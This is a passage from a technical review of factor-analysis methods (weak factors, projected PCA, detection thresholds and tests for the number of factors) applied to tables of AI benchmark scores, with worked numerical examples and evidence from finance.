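The limit of 1/2 turned out to come from the method of proof. Choi and Yuan (2024), in *High Dimensional Factor Analysis with Weak Factors*, compared PCA's estimates with those from an imaginary table in which one row contains no noise. The real noise in that row is independent of the imaginary table's estimates, so most of its effect averages out. Earlier proofs had used a cruder bound that ignored this. Choi and Yuan found that PCA can be consistent and asymptotically normal for any α above 0, provided the noise is not too strongly correlated. When the numbers of benchmarks and models are similar, their conditions are:

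| Noise is correlated across | Factors consistent | Factors normal | Loadings normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | α > 0 | α > 0 | α > αᵢ/2 |
| Benchmarks only | α > 0 | α > 0 | α > 1/3 and α > αᵢ/2 |
| Models only | α > 1/4 | α > 1/3 | α > αᵢ/2 |
| Both | α > 1/4 | α > 1/3 | α > 1/3 and α > αᵢ/2 |

Here the loading of benchmark i is at most of order p^((αᵢ − 1)/2). If all loadings are about equal, αᵢ equals α and the condition α > αᵢ/2 always holds. If a benchmark keeps a large loading while most others shrink, αᵢ = 1 and the condition becomes α > 1/2. Correlation across models harms ability estimates more than correlation across benchmarks does. This matters for leaderboards, where several models often come from one developer and may share quirks.

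Fan, Yan and Zheng (2024), in *When can weak latent factors be statistically inferred?*, lowered the required signal strength further. They proved asymptotic normality for signal strengths that grow only like a power of log p when p and T, the number of models, are similar. As p rises from 100 to 10,000, log p doubles from 4.6 to 9.2, while √p rises from 10 to 100. Their proof allows noise to be correlated across benchmarks but requires it to be independent across models.

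The theory requires a stronger signal when there are far more rows than columns. The signal strength must then be at least (p/T) log p times an unspecified constant. For 16,000 test items and 15 models, this is about 10,300 times the constant, so the average squared loading would have to be at least 0.65 times the constant. Few test items are likely to be that informative about a secondary factor.

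### The detection threshold

These results describe what happens as tables grow, but an evaluator has one table and wants to know whether its leading component means anything. When the noise is independent and normal with a variance of one, there is a simple answer. PCA looks for the direction in which scores vary most, and a table with many benchmarks has many directions, some of which vary a lot by chance. Without any factor, the eigenvalues of YY'/T, where Y is the score matrix, fill a band with its upper edge at (1 + √(p/T))². A factor stands out from the noise only if

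S > √(p/T)

This is the detection threshold. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, derived it for large tables, along with the accuracy of the estimates. Above the threshold, the squared correlation between the leading component and the true factor approaches

r² = (S² − p/T) / (S(S + 1))

Below the threshold, the correlation between the estimated and true directions approaches zero. Bykhovskaya, Gorin and Sodin (2025) write in *How Weak Are Weak Factors?* that the estimated direction then "contains no information about the truth and can be discarded".

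A factor with a loading of 0.1 on each of 100 benchmarks accounts for about 1% of each benchmark's variance. Its signal strength is 100 × 0.1² = 1. With 50 models, the threshold is √(100/50) ≈ 1.41, so PCA does not detect the factor. The leading component would still have a correlation of around 0.14 with the factor, positive or negative, by chance alone. The evaluator would need 100 models to lower the threshold to 1.

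Adding benchmarks can make the factor easier or harder for PCA to find. If 300 new benchmarks also have loadings of 0.1, the signal strength rises to 4 while the threshold only doubles to 2.83, and PCA starts to find the factor. If the new benchmarks are unrelated to the factor, the threshold still doubles but the signal strength stays at 1.

### What projection does to the threshold

We can derive the effect of projection by applying the same result to the projected scores. The derivation assumes an ideal case in which the noise is independent and normal with variance one, and the characteristics are chosen without looking at the scores. Let J be the total number of columns in the table of basis functions Φ, and let R² be the share of the squared loadings that these columns explain.

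1. Choose J perpendicular columns of length one that span the same space as Φ, and put them in a matrix Q. The projection matrix is then P = QQ'.
2. Projected PCA uses the eigenvectors of Y'PY, which equals (Q'Y)'(Q'Y). It is therefore ordinary PCA on Q'Y, a table with J rows instead of p.
3. Each row of Q'Y is a weighted sum of the original rows, with squared weights that add up to one. Because the sets of weights are perpendicular, the noise in Q'Y is again independent with variance one.
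4. The squared loadings in Q'Y add up to R²S, the part of the signal that the characteristics explain.

So projection has two effects. The threshold falls from √(p/T) to √(J/T), while the signal strength falls from S to R²S. Projected PCA detects the factor if R²S > √(J/T), and this is easier to satisfy than the original condition when

R² > √(J/p)

In the example, five basis functions lower the threshold from 1.41 to √(5/50) = 0.32. If the characteristics explain the loadings completely, all of the signal remains, and the correlation between the estimated and true factors is about 0.67. Knowing every loading would only raise this to 0.71. The correlation falls to about 0.33 if R² = 0.4, and if R² = 0.2, the remaining signal is below the threshold and projection fails too.

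When all the loadings equal 0.1, a column of ones explains them completely, so R² = 1 is easy to achieve. The lower values apply to factors that are harder to describe. Suppose the loadings are 0.1 on some benchmarks and −0.1 on others, and a yes-or-no characteristic of each benchmark predicts the sign. If the prediction is right for 82 of the 100 benchmarks, the characteristic explains about 40% of the squared loadings. If it is right for 72, it explains about 20%, which may be too little to reveal the factor.

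The formula for r² also shows what happens to stronger factors. This table gives the correlation with the true factor for 100 benchmarks, 50 models and five basis functions:

| Signal strength | Ordinary PCA | Projected, R² = 1 | Projected, R² = 0.4 | Projected, R² = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.81 |

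At a signal strength of 5, ordinary PCA beats projection unless the characteristics explain more than about 68% of the squared loadings. At a signal strength of 10, the threshold rises to about 83%. Projection discards the part of the signal that the characteristics don't explain, and it gains little in return when the factor is strong. This suggests using ordinary PCA for general ability across a wide range of models, and projection for factors that ordinary PCA misses or barely detects.

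These figures hold in the limit of large tables. With only five rows in the projected table, actual correlations would scatter widely around them. Noise that several benchmarks share would also change the figures.

The rule is stricter than the one for the overall signal-to-noise ratio, which improves whenever R² exceeds J/p. PCA mistakes the largest chance pattern in the noise for a factor, and that pattern shrinks more slowly than the total noise. With 40 benchmarks and six basis functions, the characteristics must explain 39% of the squared loadings to lower the threshold, compared with 15% to improve the overall ratio.

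Projection is much more promising for single test items. For the 16,108 questions of Zhou and colleagues and 72 columns built from their demand scales, √(J/p) is only 0.07, so projection would break even with ordinary PCA if the scales explained 7% of the squared loadings. With 15 models, the threshold for ordinary PCA is a signal strength of about 33. Projection would lower it to about 11 if the scales explained 20% of the squared loadings. If we instead averaged the scales within each of the 20 benchmarks and used 18 columns, they would have to explain 95% to break even. These numbers are rough, because the theory assumes a large table and we have only 15 models, and because the noise in pass-or-fail answers does not have equal variance.

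The 2016 theorems of Fan and colleagues do not cover weak factors because they assume genuine projection, under which R²S grows in proportion to p and the factor is therefore strong, with α = 1. The theorems allow for more realistic noise than this derivation does, and that noise is why projection helps with strong factors in their setting. When noise is independent with equal variance, ordinary PCA can estimate a strong factor from a fixed number of models as the number of benchmarks grows. The 1/T² error that projection removes arises when the noise is correlated across models or varies more in some models than in others.

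### Preset weights and borrowed loadings

Projected PCA still has to pick one direction out of J, and noise can make it pick the wrong one. Fan and Liao's diversified projections avoid this step by fixing the weights in advance. If a single set of weights captures a share R² of the squared loadings, the weighted average correlates with the factor at √(R²S/(R²S + 1)) under ideal noise. For any positive R², this correlation is above zero no matter how small S is, so there is no threshold. In the example with S = 1, the correlation is 0.53 for R² = 0.4 and 0.41 for R² = 0.2, compared with 0.33 and 0 for projection onto five columns.

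An evaluator who has a good guess at the loadings should therefore use that guess directly. Projected PCA is more useful when the evaluator knows which characteristics matter but not how they combine.

Random weights can't replace informed ones, because J random directions keep on average a share J/p of the signal, which is always less than the √(J/p) needed to lower the threshold. Random projections can still help with prediction. In *Diffusion index forecasts under weaker loadings*, Boot and Keijsers (2025) compared forecasts from PCA, from averaging over many random projections, and from ridge regression, which keeps all the predictors but shrinks their coefficients. All three methods are consistent under the same conditions on the loadings, although PCA can converge faster when predictors far outnumber observations. On economic data, PCA gave the best forecasts in about 10% of cases when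 there were more observations than predictors, and in close to 40% when there were three times as many predictors as observations. Someone who only wants to predict a missing benchmark score may not need to identify the factor.

Good weights can come from other data. He et al. run PCA on several related datasets, convert each set of estimated loadings into a projection matrix and average the matrices. The leading eigenvectors of the average describe the loadings the datasets share. Using other datasets makes weak factors easier to estimate if those datasets are similar enough to the one under study, but can make the estimates worse otherwise. The method therefore includes a similarity test for choosing which datasets to use.

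For a leaderboard, last year's models are an obvious source of loading estimates. Suppose that 200 older models took the same 100 benchmarks, with the same loadings of 0.1. The threshold for those models is √(100/200) = 0.71, so PCA detects the factor, and the formulas of Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi imply a squared cosine of 1/3 between the estimated and true loadings. If the loadings have not changed since, using these estimates as weights for the 50 new models gives scores that have a correlation of 0.5 with the factor, whereas PCA on the new models alone fails to detect it.

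### Choosing the benchmarks

Another way to handle a weak factor is to change the test set. Giglio, Xiu and Zhang (2021) argue in *Test Assets and Weak Factors* that weakness is a property of the set of assets being studied rather than of the factor itself. A factor is weak when it affects few of the chosen assets, so the same factor may be strong in another set. Their method, supervised PCA, alternates between selecting assets that are informative about a target and extracting a principal component from them.

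The same argument applies to benchmarks. Suppose a factor has a loading of 0.32 on ten benchmarks out of 100 and a loading of zero on the other 90. The signal strength is again 1, and PCA on all 100 benchmarks fails with 50 models. With only the ten relevant benchmarks, the threshold is √(10/50) = 0.45, and the estimated factor has a correlation of 0.63 with the true one. Selecting benchmarks is a kind of projection, with one basis function for each benchmark kept.

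The ten relevant benchmarks are hard to identify from the scores. Even if the evaluator knew the true factor and kept every benchmark that correlated with it significantly at the 5% level, only about half of the relevant benchmarks would pass, along with four or five irrelevant ones. Selection would be less accurate with a noisy estimate of the factor. Selecting benchmarks by known characteristics, such as whether they test deception, avoids this problem because those characteristics do not depend on the scores.

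*Supervised Factor-Augmented Matrix Regression with Weak Factors* (Hou, Gao and Tsay, 2026) extends this kind of selection to data in which each observation is a table. An AI model's scores could form such a table, with subjects as rows and answer formats as columns. The paper also discusses "projected estimation", which is easy to confuse with projected PCA but uses no outside characteristics. It first estimates the column loadings from the data, then uses them to average across columns before estimating the row loadings. When the factor is weak, the estimated column loadings are inaccurate, and Hou and colleagues show that the errors carry over into the second step.

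### Weighted PCA

If neighbouring columns of a table have similar factor values, that similarity can also separate signal from noise. *Weak Factor Analysis via Temporally Weighted PCA* (Lyu and Yuan, 2026) replaces the usual matrix YY' with YWY', where W is a matrix of weights. Ordinary PCA multiplies each column by itself, so the noise variances and correlations enter the result and can tilt the eigenvectors. W can instead multiply each column only by its neighbours. If the noise in different columns is uncorrelated, the noise products average to zero. If the factor has a correlation of 0.9 between neighbours, about 90% of the signal remains.

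To choose W from the data, Lyu and Yuan hide some entries of the table at random, try different weights for near and distant neighbours, and keep the weights that best predict the hidden entries. Under suitable conditions, their estimates are consistent even when the total signal strength shrinks toward zero.

The natural way to order a leaderboard's columns is by release date. Weighted PCA could then find an ability that improves gradually from one model to the next, but it would miss a trait that varies haphazardly between successive models. A tendency to refuse requests might vary this way if it depended mainly on the developer's policy. Shared noise could also look like a factor when one developer releases several similar models in a row.

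Lyu and Yuan place projected PCA in the same family. If we transpose the table, Y'PY has the same form as their matrix, with P as the weights. Their conditions also resemble those of projected PCA, since the weights must keep enough of the signal and the noise must have mean zero given the weights. Because their error bounds allow for weak factors, their results come closer than the 2016 theorems to a general theory of projection for weak signals.

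### Measuring signal strength

All of this advice depends on S, which the evaluator has to estimate. Economists often skip this step. Bykhovskaya and colleagues reviewed about 120 papers that used factor models or related techniques in five leading economics journals between 2015 and 2025, and found that the vast majority did not assess how strong their factors were.

Well above the threshold, a factor of strength S moves the leading eigenvalue to about (S + 1)(1 + p/(TS)), so we can solve for S. Near the threshold, the eigenvalue no longer follows a normal distribution, so the usual confidence intervals are invalid. Bykhovskaya and colleagues derived the correct distribution and tabulated its quantiles, which give valid intervals for both weak and strong factors. The analyst first checks that the bulk of the eigenvalues has the shape expected of pure noise, then finds the range of signal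 strengths that could plausibly have produced the leading eigenvalue.

For 100 benchmarks and 50 models, the noise band ends at 5.83. If the leading eigenvalue is 6.0, solving for the signal strength S gives 2, which is above the threshold of 1.41 and implies a correlation of 0.58 between the leading component and the true factor. But the 95% interval for S in the tables runs from 0 to about 3.7, so there may be no factor at all. The eigenvalue would have to exceed about 6.1 to rule out a signal strength of zero, and about 6.4 to show that the leading component carries any information about the factor.

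## Tests for the number of factors

The estimators described so far take the number of factors, K, as given, but the analyst has to choose it. If K is too small, the analysis misses a real factor, and if K is too large, it treats noise as a factor.

Most rules for choosing K put the eigenvalues in descending order and try to separate those that factors produce from those that noise produces. As an example, suppose the correlation matrix of 12 benchmarks, computed from 96 models, has these eigenvalues:

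5.2, 2.0, 1.1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5, 0.45, 0.4, 0.35, 0.25, 0.2, 0.15

The eigenvalues add up to 12 because each of the 12 standardised benchmarks has a variance of one. Depending on the rule, an analyst could find one, two or three factors in this list, or as many as the software allows.

### Rules common in AI studies

The Kaiser rule keeps every factor whose eigenvalue is above 1, on the reasoning that a factor should account for more variance than a single benchmark does. It keeps three factors in the example. The rule does not correct for eigenvalues that exceed 1 by chance. In a table of pure noise with 12 rows and 96 columns, about 46% of them do, so the rule would keep five or six factors when there are none.

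A scree plot shows the eigenvalues by rank, and the analyst looks for the bend where the steep part ends. In the example, one person might see the bend after the first eigenvalue and another after the second. *Dynamic Factor Models* (2023), a history of the field, calls the method "often decried".

Parallel analysis, which John Horn proposed in 1965, replaces the fixed cutoff of 1 with a simulation:

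1. Generate many tables of random normal numbers with the same shape as the real one.
2. Compute the eigenvalues of each table's correlation matrix.
3. For each rank, find the 95th percentile of the random eigenvalues.
4. Starting with the largest, keep each real eigenvalue until one fails to exceed the percentile for its rank.

In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) ran this procedure on a real table of 12 benchmarks and 96 models. The percentiles were 1.79 for the first eigenvalue and 1.57 for the second. By that standard, our example has two factors.

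*On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) uses a variant better suited to common-factor analysis. It analyzes reduced correlation matrices, in which estimates of the communalities replace the 1s on the diagonal to exclude variance unique to a single feature.

### The edge of the noise

The upper edge of the noise band, (1 + √(p/T))², gives nearly the same cutoff without a simulation. For 12 benchmarks and 96 models, p/T is 0.125 and its square root is 0.354, so the edge is 1.354² = 1.83, compared with Zhu's 1.79.

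The edge is a limit for very large tables, and in a small table the largest noise eigenvalue scatters around it. The Tracy–Widom distribution describes this scatter, giving a mean of about 1.70 and a 95th percentile of about 1.92 for the covariance matrix of a 12 × 96 table of noise with variance one. Zhu's percentile is lower, probably because standardising the benchmarks removes chance differences in their variances, which would otherwise spread the eigenvalues further apart.

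The noise edge also explains why small samples support fewer factors. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) measured 19 behavioural traits in altered versions of three language models. Parallel analysis supported three or four factors with 73 to 89 versions of a model, but only one or two with 14 to 18. With 19 traits, the noise edge is about 2.2 for 80 versions and 4.4 for 16. The smaller samples also included only one kind of training, which may account for some of the difference.

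To use the edge, the analyst must know the noise variance. Onatski's test from 2009 avoids this by comparing gaps between eigenvalues:

R(κ) = the largest value of (λ_j − λ_{j+1}) / (λ_{j+1} − λ_{j+2}) for j = 1, …, κ

Here λ_j is the j-th largest eigenvalue. If all the eigenvalues come from noise, neighbouring gaps are of similar size, and the noise variance cancels out of the ratio. A factor creates one gap much larger than the next. The test for more than k factors starts at j = k + 1 instead of j = 1. The theory requires either normally distributed noise or many more observations than variables.

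The analyst also has to choose κ. In *Tracy-Widom, Gaussian, and Bootstrap*, Dörnemann and Lopes (2025) show that the test can fail if there are more than κ strong factors, because then every ratio compares two large gaps. A larger κ avoids this but raises the critical value, so the test misses more real factors. Dörnemann and Lopes instead divide the first gap, λ₁ − λ₂, by an estimate of its scale.

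The null hypothesis of Dörnemann and Lopes's test, that the leading factor is below the detection threshold, is also more useful to an evaluator. Rejecting it is evidence that the leading principal component is informative about the factor. A test whose null hypothesis is pure noise can correctly detect a factor even when that component contains no information about it. The analyst has to specify a margin around the threshold, because factors just above and just below it are nearly impossible to tell apart.

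### Rules from econometrics

Bai and Ng proposed a family of information criteria in 2002 that balance fit against the number of factors. One common version chooses the k that minimises

IC(k) = log V(k) + k × ((p + T)/(pT)) × log(pT/(p + T))

where V(k) is the average squared residual after removing k principal components. For 12 benchmarks and 96 models, the penalty is 0.222 per factor, so another factor is worth adding only if it removes at least 20% of the remaining variance.

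The criterion IC(k) works in large tables with strong factors but fails with 12 benchmarks. After seven factors are removed, only five eigenvalues remain, and the largest must account for at least a fifth of their sum. Every further factor then lowers the criterion, even if the data are pure noise. In our example, IC(k) falls at every step, so it selects whatever maximum number of factors the analyst sets. *Simpler Proofs for Approximate Factor Models of Large Dimensions* (2020) describes a more conservative version that adds a data-dependent penalty for each factor, meant to keep out weak factors and noise.

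Ahn and Horenstein's eigenvalue ratio method chooses the k that maximises λ_k/λ_{k+1} and needs no penalty. In the example the ratio is 2.6 at k = 1, 1.8 at k = 2 and 1.4 at k = 3, so the rule gives one factor. Their growth ratio applies the same idea to the rate at which the residual variance falls.

Onatski's later rule, from 2010, chooses the largest k for which the difference λ_k − λ_{k+1} is at least some constant. *Sparse Approximate Factor Estimation for High-Dimensional Covariance Matrices* (2019) uses this rule because it does not explicitly require every factor to be strong, although it still needs a clear gap between the factors and the noise.

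| Rule | Criterion in the example | Factors found |
|---|---|---|
| Kaiser | Eigenvalue above 1 | 3 |
| Scree plot | Bend in the curve | 1 or 2 |
| Parallel analysis | Above 1.79, then 1.57, and so on | 2 |
| Bai and Ng | Penalty of 0.222 per factor | The maximum allowed |
| Eigenvalue ratio | Largest ratio | 1 |
| Eigenvalue difference | Gap of at least 0.5 | 2 |

The rules can also give different answers on real scores. Parallel analysis, the Kaiser rule and the scree plot all gave one factor for Zhu's table, but the Bayesian information criterion, another measure that weighs fit against complexity, gave four.

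### Missed factors and false ones

With 12 benchmarks and 96 models, the detection threshold is a signal strength of 0.354. Suppose a factor has a loading of 0.3 on three benchmarks, in units where the noise variance is one. Its signal strength is 3 × 0.3² = 0.27, which is below the threshold, so the leading eigenvalue behaves as it would without the factor. If the factor has the same loading on six benchmarks, its strength is 0.54 and the leading eigenvalue is typically about 1.90. This is above the edge of 1.83 but below the Tracy–Widom 95th percentile of 1.92, so a test would still miss the factor about half the time.

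A strong first factor can also hide a second one. In Zhu's data the first eigenvalue is 9.53, so the other eleven add up to only 2.47. The second eigenvalue is 0.91, or 37% of that remainder. Parallel analysis rejects it because it is below the cutoff of 1.57, which would take up 64% of the remainder. But the cutoff comes from random tables with no first factor, which leaves much more variance for their second eigenvalue. If the remaining variance of 2.47 were noise spread evenly over eleven directions, the largest noise eigenvalue would be about 0.40, less than half of 0.91.

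This does not prove that a second factor exists, since a single benchmark with a lot of variance of its own could produce the same eigenvalue, but it makes "one factor" a weaker conclusion than it appears. The eigenvalue ratio has the same problem. In Zhu's data it is 10.5 at k = 1 and cannot exceed 5.8 at k = 2, whatever the third eigenvalue is.

Correlated noise causes the opposite error, which is finding a factor that doesn't exist. Suppose 12 benchmarks measure nothing in common, but one AI judge marks four of them, and its quirks give their noise a pairwise correlation of 0.3. The largest eigenvalue of the true correlation matrix is then 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9. With 96 models, the observed eigenvalue would be about 2.16, and parallel analysis would report a factor. Testing more models makes this false finding more certain, because the noise edge falls towards 1 while the eigenvalue stays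 near 1.9. The test cannot distinguish the judge's quirks from a skill that only those four benchmarks require.

Some rules can give the wrong number of factors when noise variances are unequal, even if the noise is uncorrelated. Cai, Han and Pan (2017), in *Limiting Laws for Divergent Spiked Eigenvalues and Largest Non-Spiked Eigenvalue*, found that criteria derived for equal noise eigenvalues may miscount when those eigenvalues differ. Standardising the benchmarks makes their total variances equal but does not solve this, because a benchmark that depends less on the common factors still has more noise.

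### Counting factors after projection

Fan and colleagues apply the eigenvalue ratio to the projected scores. Their estimate of the number of factors is

K̂ = the k that maximises λ_k(Y'PY) / λ_{k+1}(Y'PY), for 0 < k < Jd/2

Jd is the number of columns in the table of basis functions, as before. The upper limit on k is needed because Y'PY has at most Jd eigenvalues above zero. Without it, ratios near the end of the list would divide by a value close to zero and could be misleadingly large.

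Fan and colleagues prove that the estimated number of factors is correct with probability approaching one as the number of benchmarks p and the number of models T both grow, provided that J grows more slowly than both √p and T. p may grow much faster than T. The noise may be correlated across benchmarks and models, as long as its variance neither grows without bound nor shrinks to zero in any direction, and extreme values must be about as rare as under a normal distribution. Projected PCA can estimate the factors themselves from a fixed number of models, but the proof for the number of factors requires T to grow. Like their other theorems, it does not cover weak factors.

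The smallest permitted k is 1, so the estimator can never return zero common factors. Even if the scores are pure noise, one of the ratios is the largest, and the estimator returns the corresponding k.

The upper limit also matters when there are few characteristics. With Jd = 4, the only whole number between 0 and 2 is 1, so the answer is one factor whatever the data. A column of ones and a yes-or-no characteristic make Jd = 2, which leaves no permitted value. Five or six columns allow up to two factors. In general, counting up to K factors requires at least 2K + 1 columns.

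However, projection lowers the detection threshold only if the characteristics explain more than √(Jd/p) of the squared loadings, and adding columns raises this minimum. To count up to two factors among 12 benchmarks, an analyst needs five columns, which must explain 65% of the squared loadings. Counting up to three factors among 40 benchmarks takes seven columns, which must explain 42%.

### Testing for no common factor

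The test S_G assumes that a factor exists and tests whether the characteristics explain its loadings, so it does not fill this gap. The best candidate is a test in *Eigenvalue tests for the number of latent factors in short panels* (Fortin, Gagliardini and Scaillet, 2022). It uses known characteristics, as projected PCA does, and tests the hypothesis of k factors, where k can be zero, against the alternative of more than k.

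For each model t, the test first averages the products of scores and characteristics:

ξ(t) = (1/p) × Σ z(i) y(i,t)

Here z(i) is the list of characteristics of benchmark i, which can be its row in the table of basis functions, and the sum runs over all p benchmarks. As in projected PCA, noise unrelated to the characteristics averages out as p grows. The test statistic is the sum of all but the k largest eigenvalues of the average of ξ(t)ξ(t)'. If there are k factors, the eigenvalues in this sum should all be close to zero.

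For k = 0, the statistic leaves nothing out, so if the columns of z are uncorrelated and scaled to a mean square of one, multiplying it by pT gives the sum of the squared projected scores. When the noise is independent with equal variance, this sum divided by the noise variance has a chi-squared distribution with Jd × (T − 1) degrees of freedom, where the −1 comes from subtracting the row means. The general version of the test allows unequal variances and correlations, and takes its critical values from a weighted sum of chi-squared variables.

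Ordinary PCA cannot detect the factor in the earlier case of 100 benchmarks, 50 models and a loading of 0.1 on every benchmark. With five columns, the sum averages 245 under pure noise, and the 5% critical value is about 283. If the characteristics explain the loadings completely, the factor raises the average to 295, and the test would detect it about two times in three. If they explain only 40% of the squared loadings, the test would detect it about one time in four. These figures assume that the noise variance is known.

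The test can also count more factors than the projected eigenvalue ratio. The number of columns only has to exceed the number of factors being tested, so four columns are enough to test for zero, one, two or three factors. But when the test does not reject zero factors, there may still be a factor that the chosen characteristics don't pick up.

Parallel analysis of the projected scores would be a simpler alternative. The analyst would multiply random tables by the same P and check whether the leading eigenvalue of the real projected scores exceeds that of 95% of the projected random tables. With ideal noise, the upper edge of the eigenvalues of Y'PY/T is (1 + √(Jd/T))², or 1.73 for five columns (Jd = 5) and 50 models (T = 50).

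Other tests for zero factors do not use characteristics:

- **Sphericity tests** check whether the data are consistent with uncorrelated noise of equal variance. Li, Han and Yao (2019), in *Asymptotic joint distribution of extreme eigenvalues and trace*, note that these tests have some power even below the detection threshold. But they cannot count factors, and unequal or correlated noise can also cause a rejection.
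- **A mock eigenvalue**, which Ahn and Horenstein place before the first real one, gives their ratio a value at k = 0. The same device could be added to the projected ratio, but Fan and colleagues' proof does not cover it.
- **A residual check** is useful when the analyst has already removed a known influence, such as release date. *A diagnostic criterion for approximate factor structure* (2016) compares the largest eigenvalue of the residuals with a Bai–Ng penalty to see whether at least one common factor remains.

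### Tables with one short side

Many tables of AI scores have one short side, such as eight benchmarks with hundreds of models, or 15 models with thousands of test items. *Latent Factor Analysis in Short Panels* (Fortin, Gagliardini and Scaillet, 2024) develops a test for the number of factors in tables of this shape. The theory lets the long side grow while the short side, of length m, stays fixed.

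The test fits k factors and a separate noise variance for each of the m units on the short side. It then checks whether any covariance between those units remains unexplained. The analyst starts with k = 0 and adds a factor each time the test rejects. The test uses no characteristics, so the analyst can use it to look for factors that projection would miss.

The number of factors it can test is limited by its degrees of freedom:

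½((m − k)² − m − k)

With eight benchmarks, there are 36 distinct variances and covariances to explain. A four-factor model has 32 loadings and eight noise variances, but six of these 40 parameters are redundant because the factors can be rotated. That leaves 34 parameters and two degrees of freedom. A five-factor model would have −2 degrees of freedom, so eight benchmarks allow a test of at most four factors. Four benchmarks allow a test of at most one factor, 12 allow seven, and a table of items with 15 models allows nine.

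When the short side consists of models, a test should allow each model its own noise variance. On pass-or-fail items, a model's sampling variance is 0.25 at a pass rate of 50% but only 0.0475 at 95%, so the noise cannot be equal across models of very different ability. Fortin and colleagues simulated a test based on gaps between eigenvalues that wrongly assumes equal variances. With a short side of 24, the number of factors it found often averaged more than ten when there were two. The classical chi-squared test for factor analysis rejected the correct number about 85% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

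The newer test allows correlated noise among related units on the long side, such as clusters of similar test items, but noise must be uncorrelated between units on the short side. If two of the 15 models are versions of the same system and make the same mistakes, the test may count those mistakes as another factor.

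## Evidence from simulations and stock returns

A researcher can measure an estimator's error directly in a simulation because the true factors are known. With real data, a researcher can't measure that error but can test whether characteristics explain the loadings. Fan and colleagues did both using stock returns, with one row per company and one column per trading day.

### Stock returns and a simulation based on them

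The data cover the 337 companies in the S&P 500 that had complete daily prices from 2005 to 2013. Four characteristics describe each company: size, value (book value relative to market price), momentum (recent returns) and volatility. Fan and colleagues fitted three factors to the 63 trading days of the first quarter of 2006, using four spline functions per characteristic plus one constant, or 17 columns in total. Projecting onto these columns keeps about 5% of evenly spread noise. By the rule derived earlier, the projection lowers the detection threshold if the columns explain more than 22% of the squared loadings. The estimated loading curves were far from straight, so a linear regression on the characteristics would have missed part of what they explain.

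The first simulation treats these estimated curves as the true ones. It adds a small random remainder to each loading and generates factors that depend only weakly on the previous day's values. The noise has a standard deviation of about 1.3% a day for a typical company and is correlated between companies but not between days. Fan and colleagues call these correlations sparse, but they drew them with a standard deviation of 0.15 and a cutoff of 0.03. If the cutoff removed only smaller correlations, about 84% would have survived, so the noise may have been more widely correlated than the theory assumes.

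The simulated tables had between 20 and 500 companies (p) and either 10 or 50 days (T), with 500 repetitions of each size. Projected PCA estimated both the factors and the loadings more accurately than ordinary PCA. Its error for the part of the loadings explained by the characteristics fell as p grew, as the theory predicts, although the estimated curves were slightly biased at the ends of each characteristic's range. Fan and colleagues report the errors only in plots, which show more clearly which method was more accurate than by how much.

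### A simpler design

The second simulation has one characteristic, x, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and three factors with loadings of x, x² − 1 and x³ − 2x, with no remainder. The number of basis functions is 3 × (p × min(T, p))^¼. With T = 10, this gives about 11 functions for 20 rows and 25 for 500 rows, so projection keeps more than half of the noise in the smallest table and 5% in the largest.

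Projected PCA was again more accurate, and its advantage in estimating the factors was greatest with T = 10. This fits the error rates given earlier. With p = 500, the 1/T² term that projection removes is 0.01 at T = 10, five times as large as 1/p, and 0.0004 at T = 50, a fifth of 1/p. For a fixed p, adding days barely improved the projected factor estimates.

Fan and colleagues also used this design to compare estimates of the number of factors from eigenvalue ratios before and after projection, with 50 repetitions for each table size. The estimates after projection were closer to the true number, three, and were almost always correct with T = 50 and more than 200 rows.

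Both simulation designs favour projection, because the first takes its true curves from projected PCA itself and in the second the characteristic explains the loadings completely. Simulations like these can show how an estimator behaves when its model is true, including whether results proved for very large tables also hold in small ones, but not whether a benchmark's subject or format explains its loadings, which the researcher decides when writing the simulation. In both designs, the average squared loading stays the same as rows are added, so every factor is strong (α = 1) and the simulations provide little evidence about weak factors.

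### Whether company characteristics explain the loadings

Fan and colleagues applied their two specification tests to the real returns in rolling windows of ten days, a month, a quarter and half a year. In almost all cases they estimated one factor, which they interpret as the market. The test of G(X) = 0 rejected strongly, so the characteristics explain at least part of how a stock responds to the market. With 337 companies, one factor and 16 basis functions, the characteristics need to explain only 7.8% of the squared loadings for this test to reject at the 5% level.

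The test rejected Γ = 0 in most periods, so the characteristics do not fully explain the loadings. Rejections were more common during 2008–2010 and less common from 2012.

This second result is less reliable in the shortest windows. The statistic, TS_Γ, divides by noise variances estimated from the same few days, and some of those estimates are much too small. If the characteristics explained the loadings completely, the factor were known, and the noise were independent and normal, TS_Γ would average about 530 in a ten-day window. That is well above its 5% critical value of 381, so the test would almost always reject a true hypothesis. In a 63-day window, the average would be about 340, and the test would wrongly reject about 8% of the time. But Fan and colleagues found that the statistics tended to be larger in longer windows, the opposite of what this distortion would produce by itself,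 so the evidence for a remainder holds up. An evaluator with only 15 models would face the same distortion and would not have longer windows to check against.

*Semiparametric Conditional Factor Models in Asset Pricing* (2021) points out that projected PCA may be inconsistent when characteristics change over time, as a company's size and momentum do, and proposes a regression-based alternative for such data. This problem is less likely to arise with benchmarks, because their subject and answer format normally stay fixed.

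### Forecasts of bond returns

Forecasts can test projection on real data, even when the true factors are unknown. In *Augmented Factor Models with Applications to Validating Market Risk Factors*, Fan, Ke and Liao (2016) forecast the extra return on US government bonds with a version of projection that uses characteristics of the columns (here, macroeconomic conditions in each period). They found that these characteristics explained much of the variation in the factors, and that the improvement from projection depends on how much of that variation they explain.

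*Feasible Weighted Projected Principal Component Analysis for Factor Models* (Choi, 2021) forecasts bond returns one year ahead using data from 1964 to 2016. The column characteristics were inflation, employment, GDP and a predictor built from forward interest rates. Choi's method runs projected PCA, estimates the noise covariance matrix from the residuals, then repeats the analysis with less weight on noisy series. It improved forecasts by about 6% to 17% over ordinary PCA and beat plain projected PCA, so projection alone does not account for the whole gain.

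The second step would be hard to apply to benchmark scores. It assumes that most noise correlations are close to zero, and the error of the estimated covariance matrix depends on √(log p / T) + 1/√p. With p = 40 benchmarks and T = 60 models, this sum is 0.41 before any constants, which is too large to give confidence in the weights.

### Weighted PCA under dependent noise

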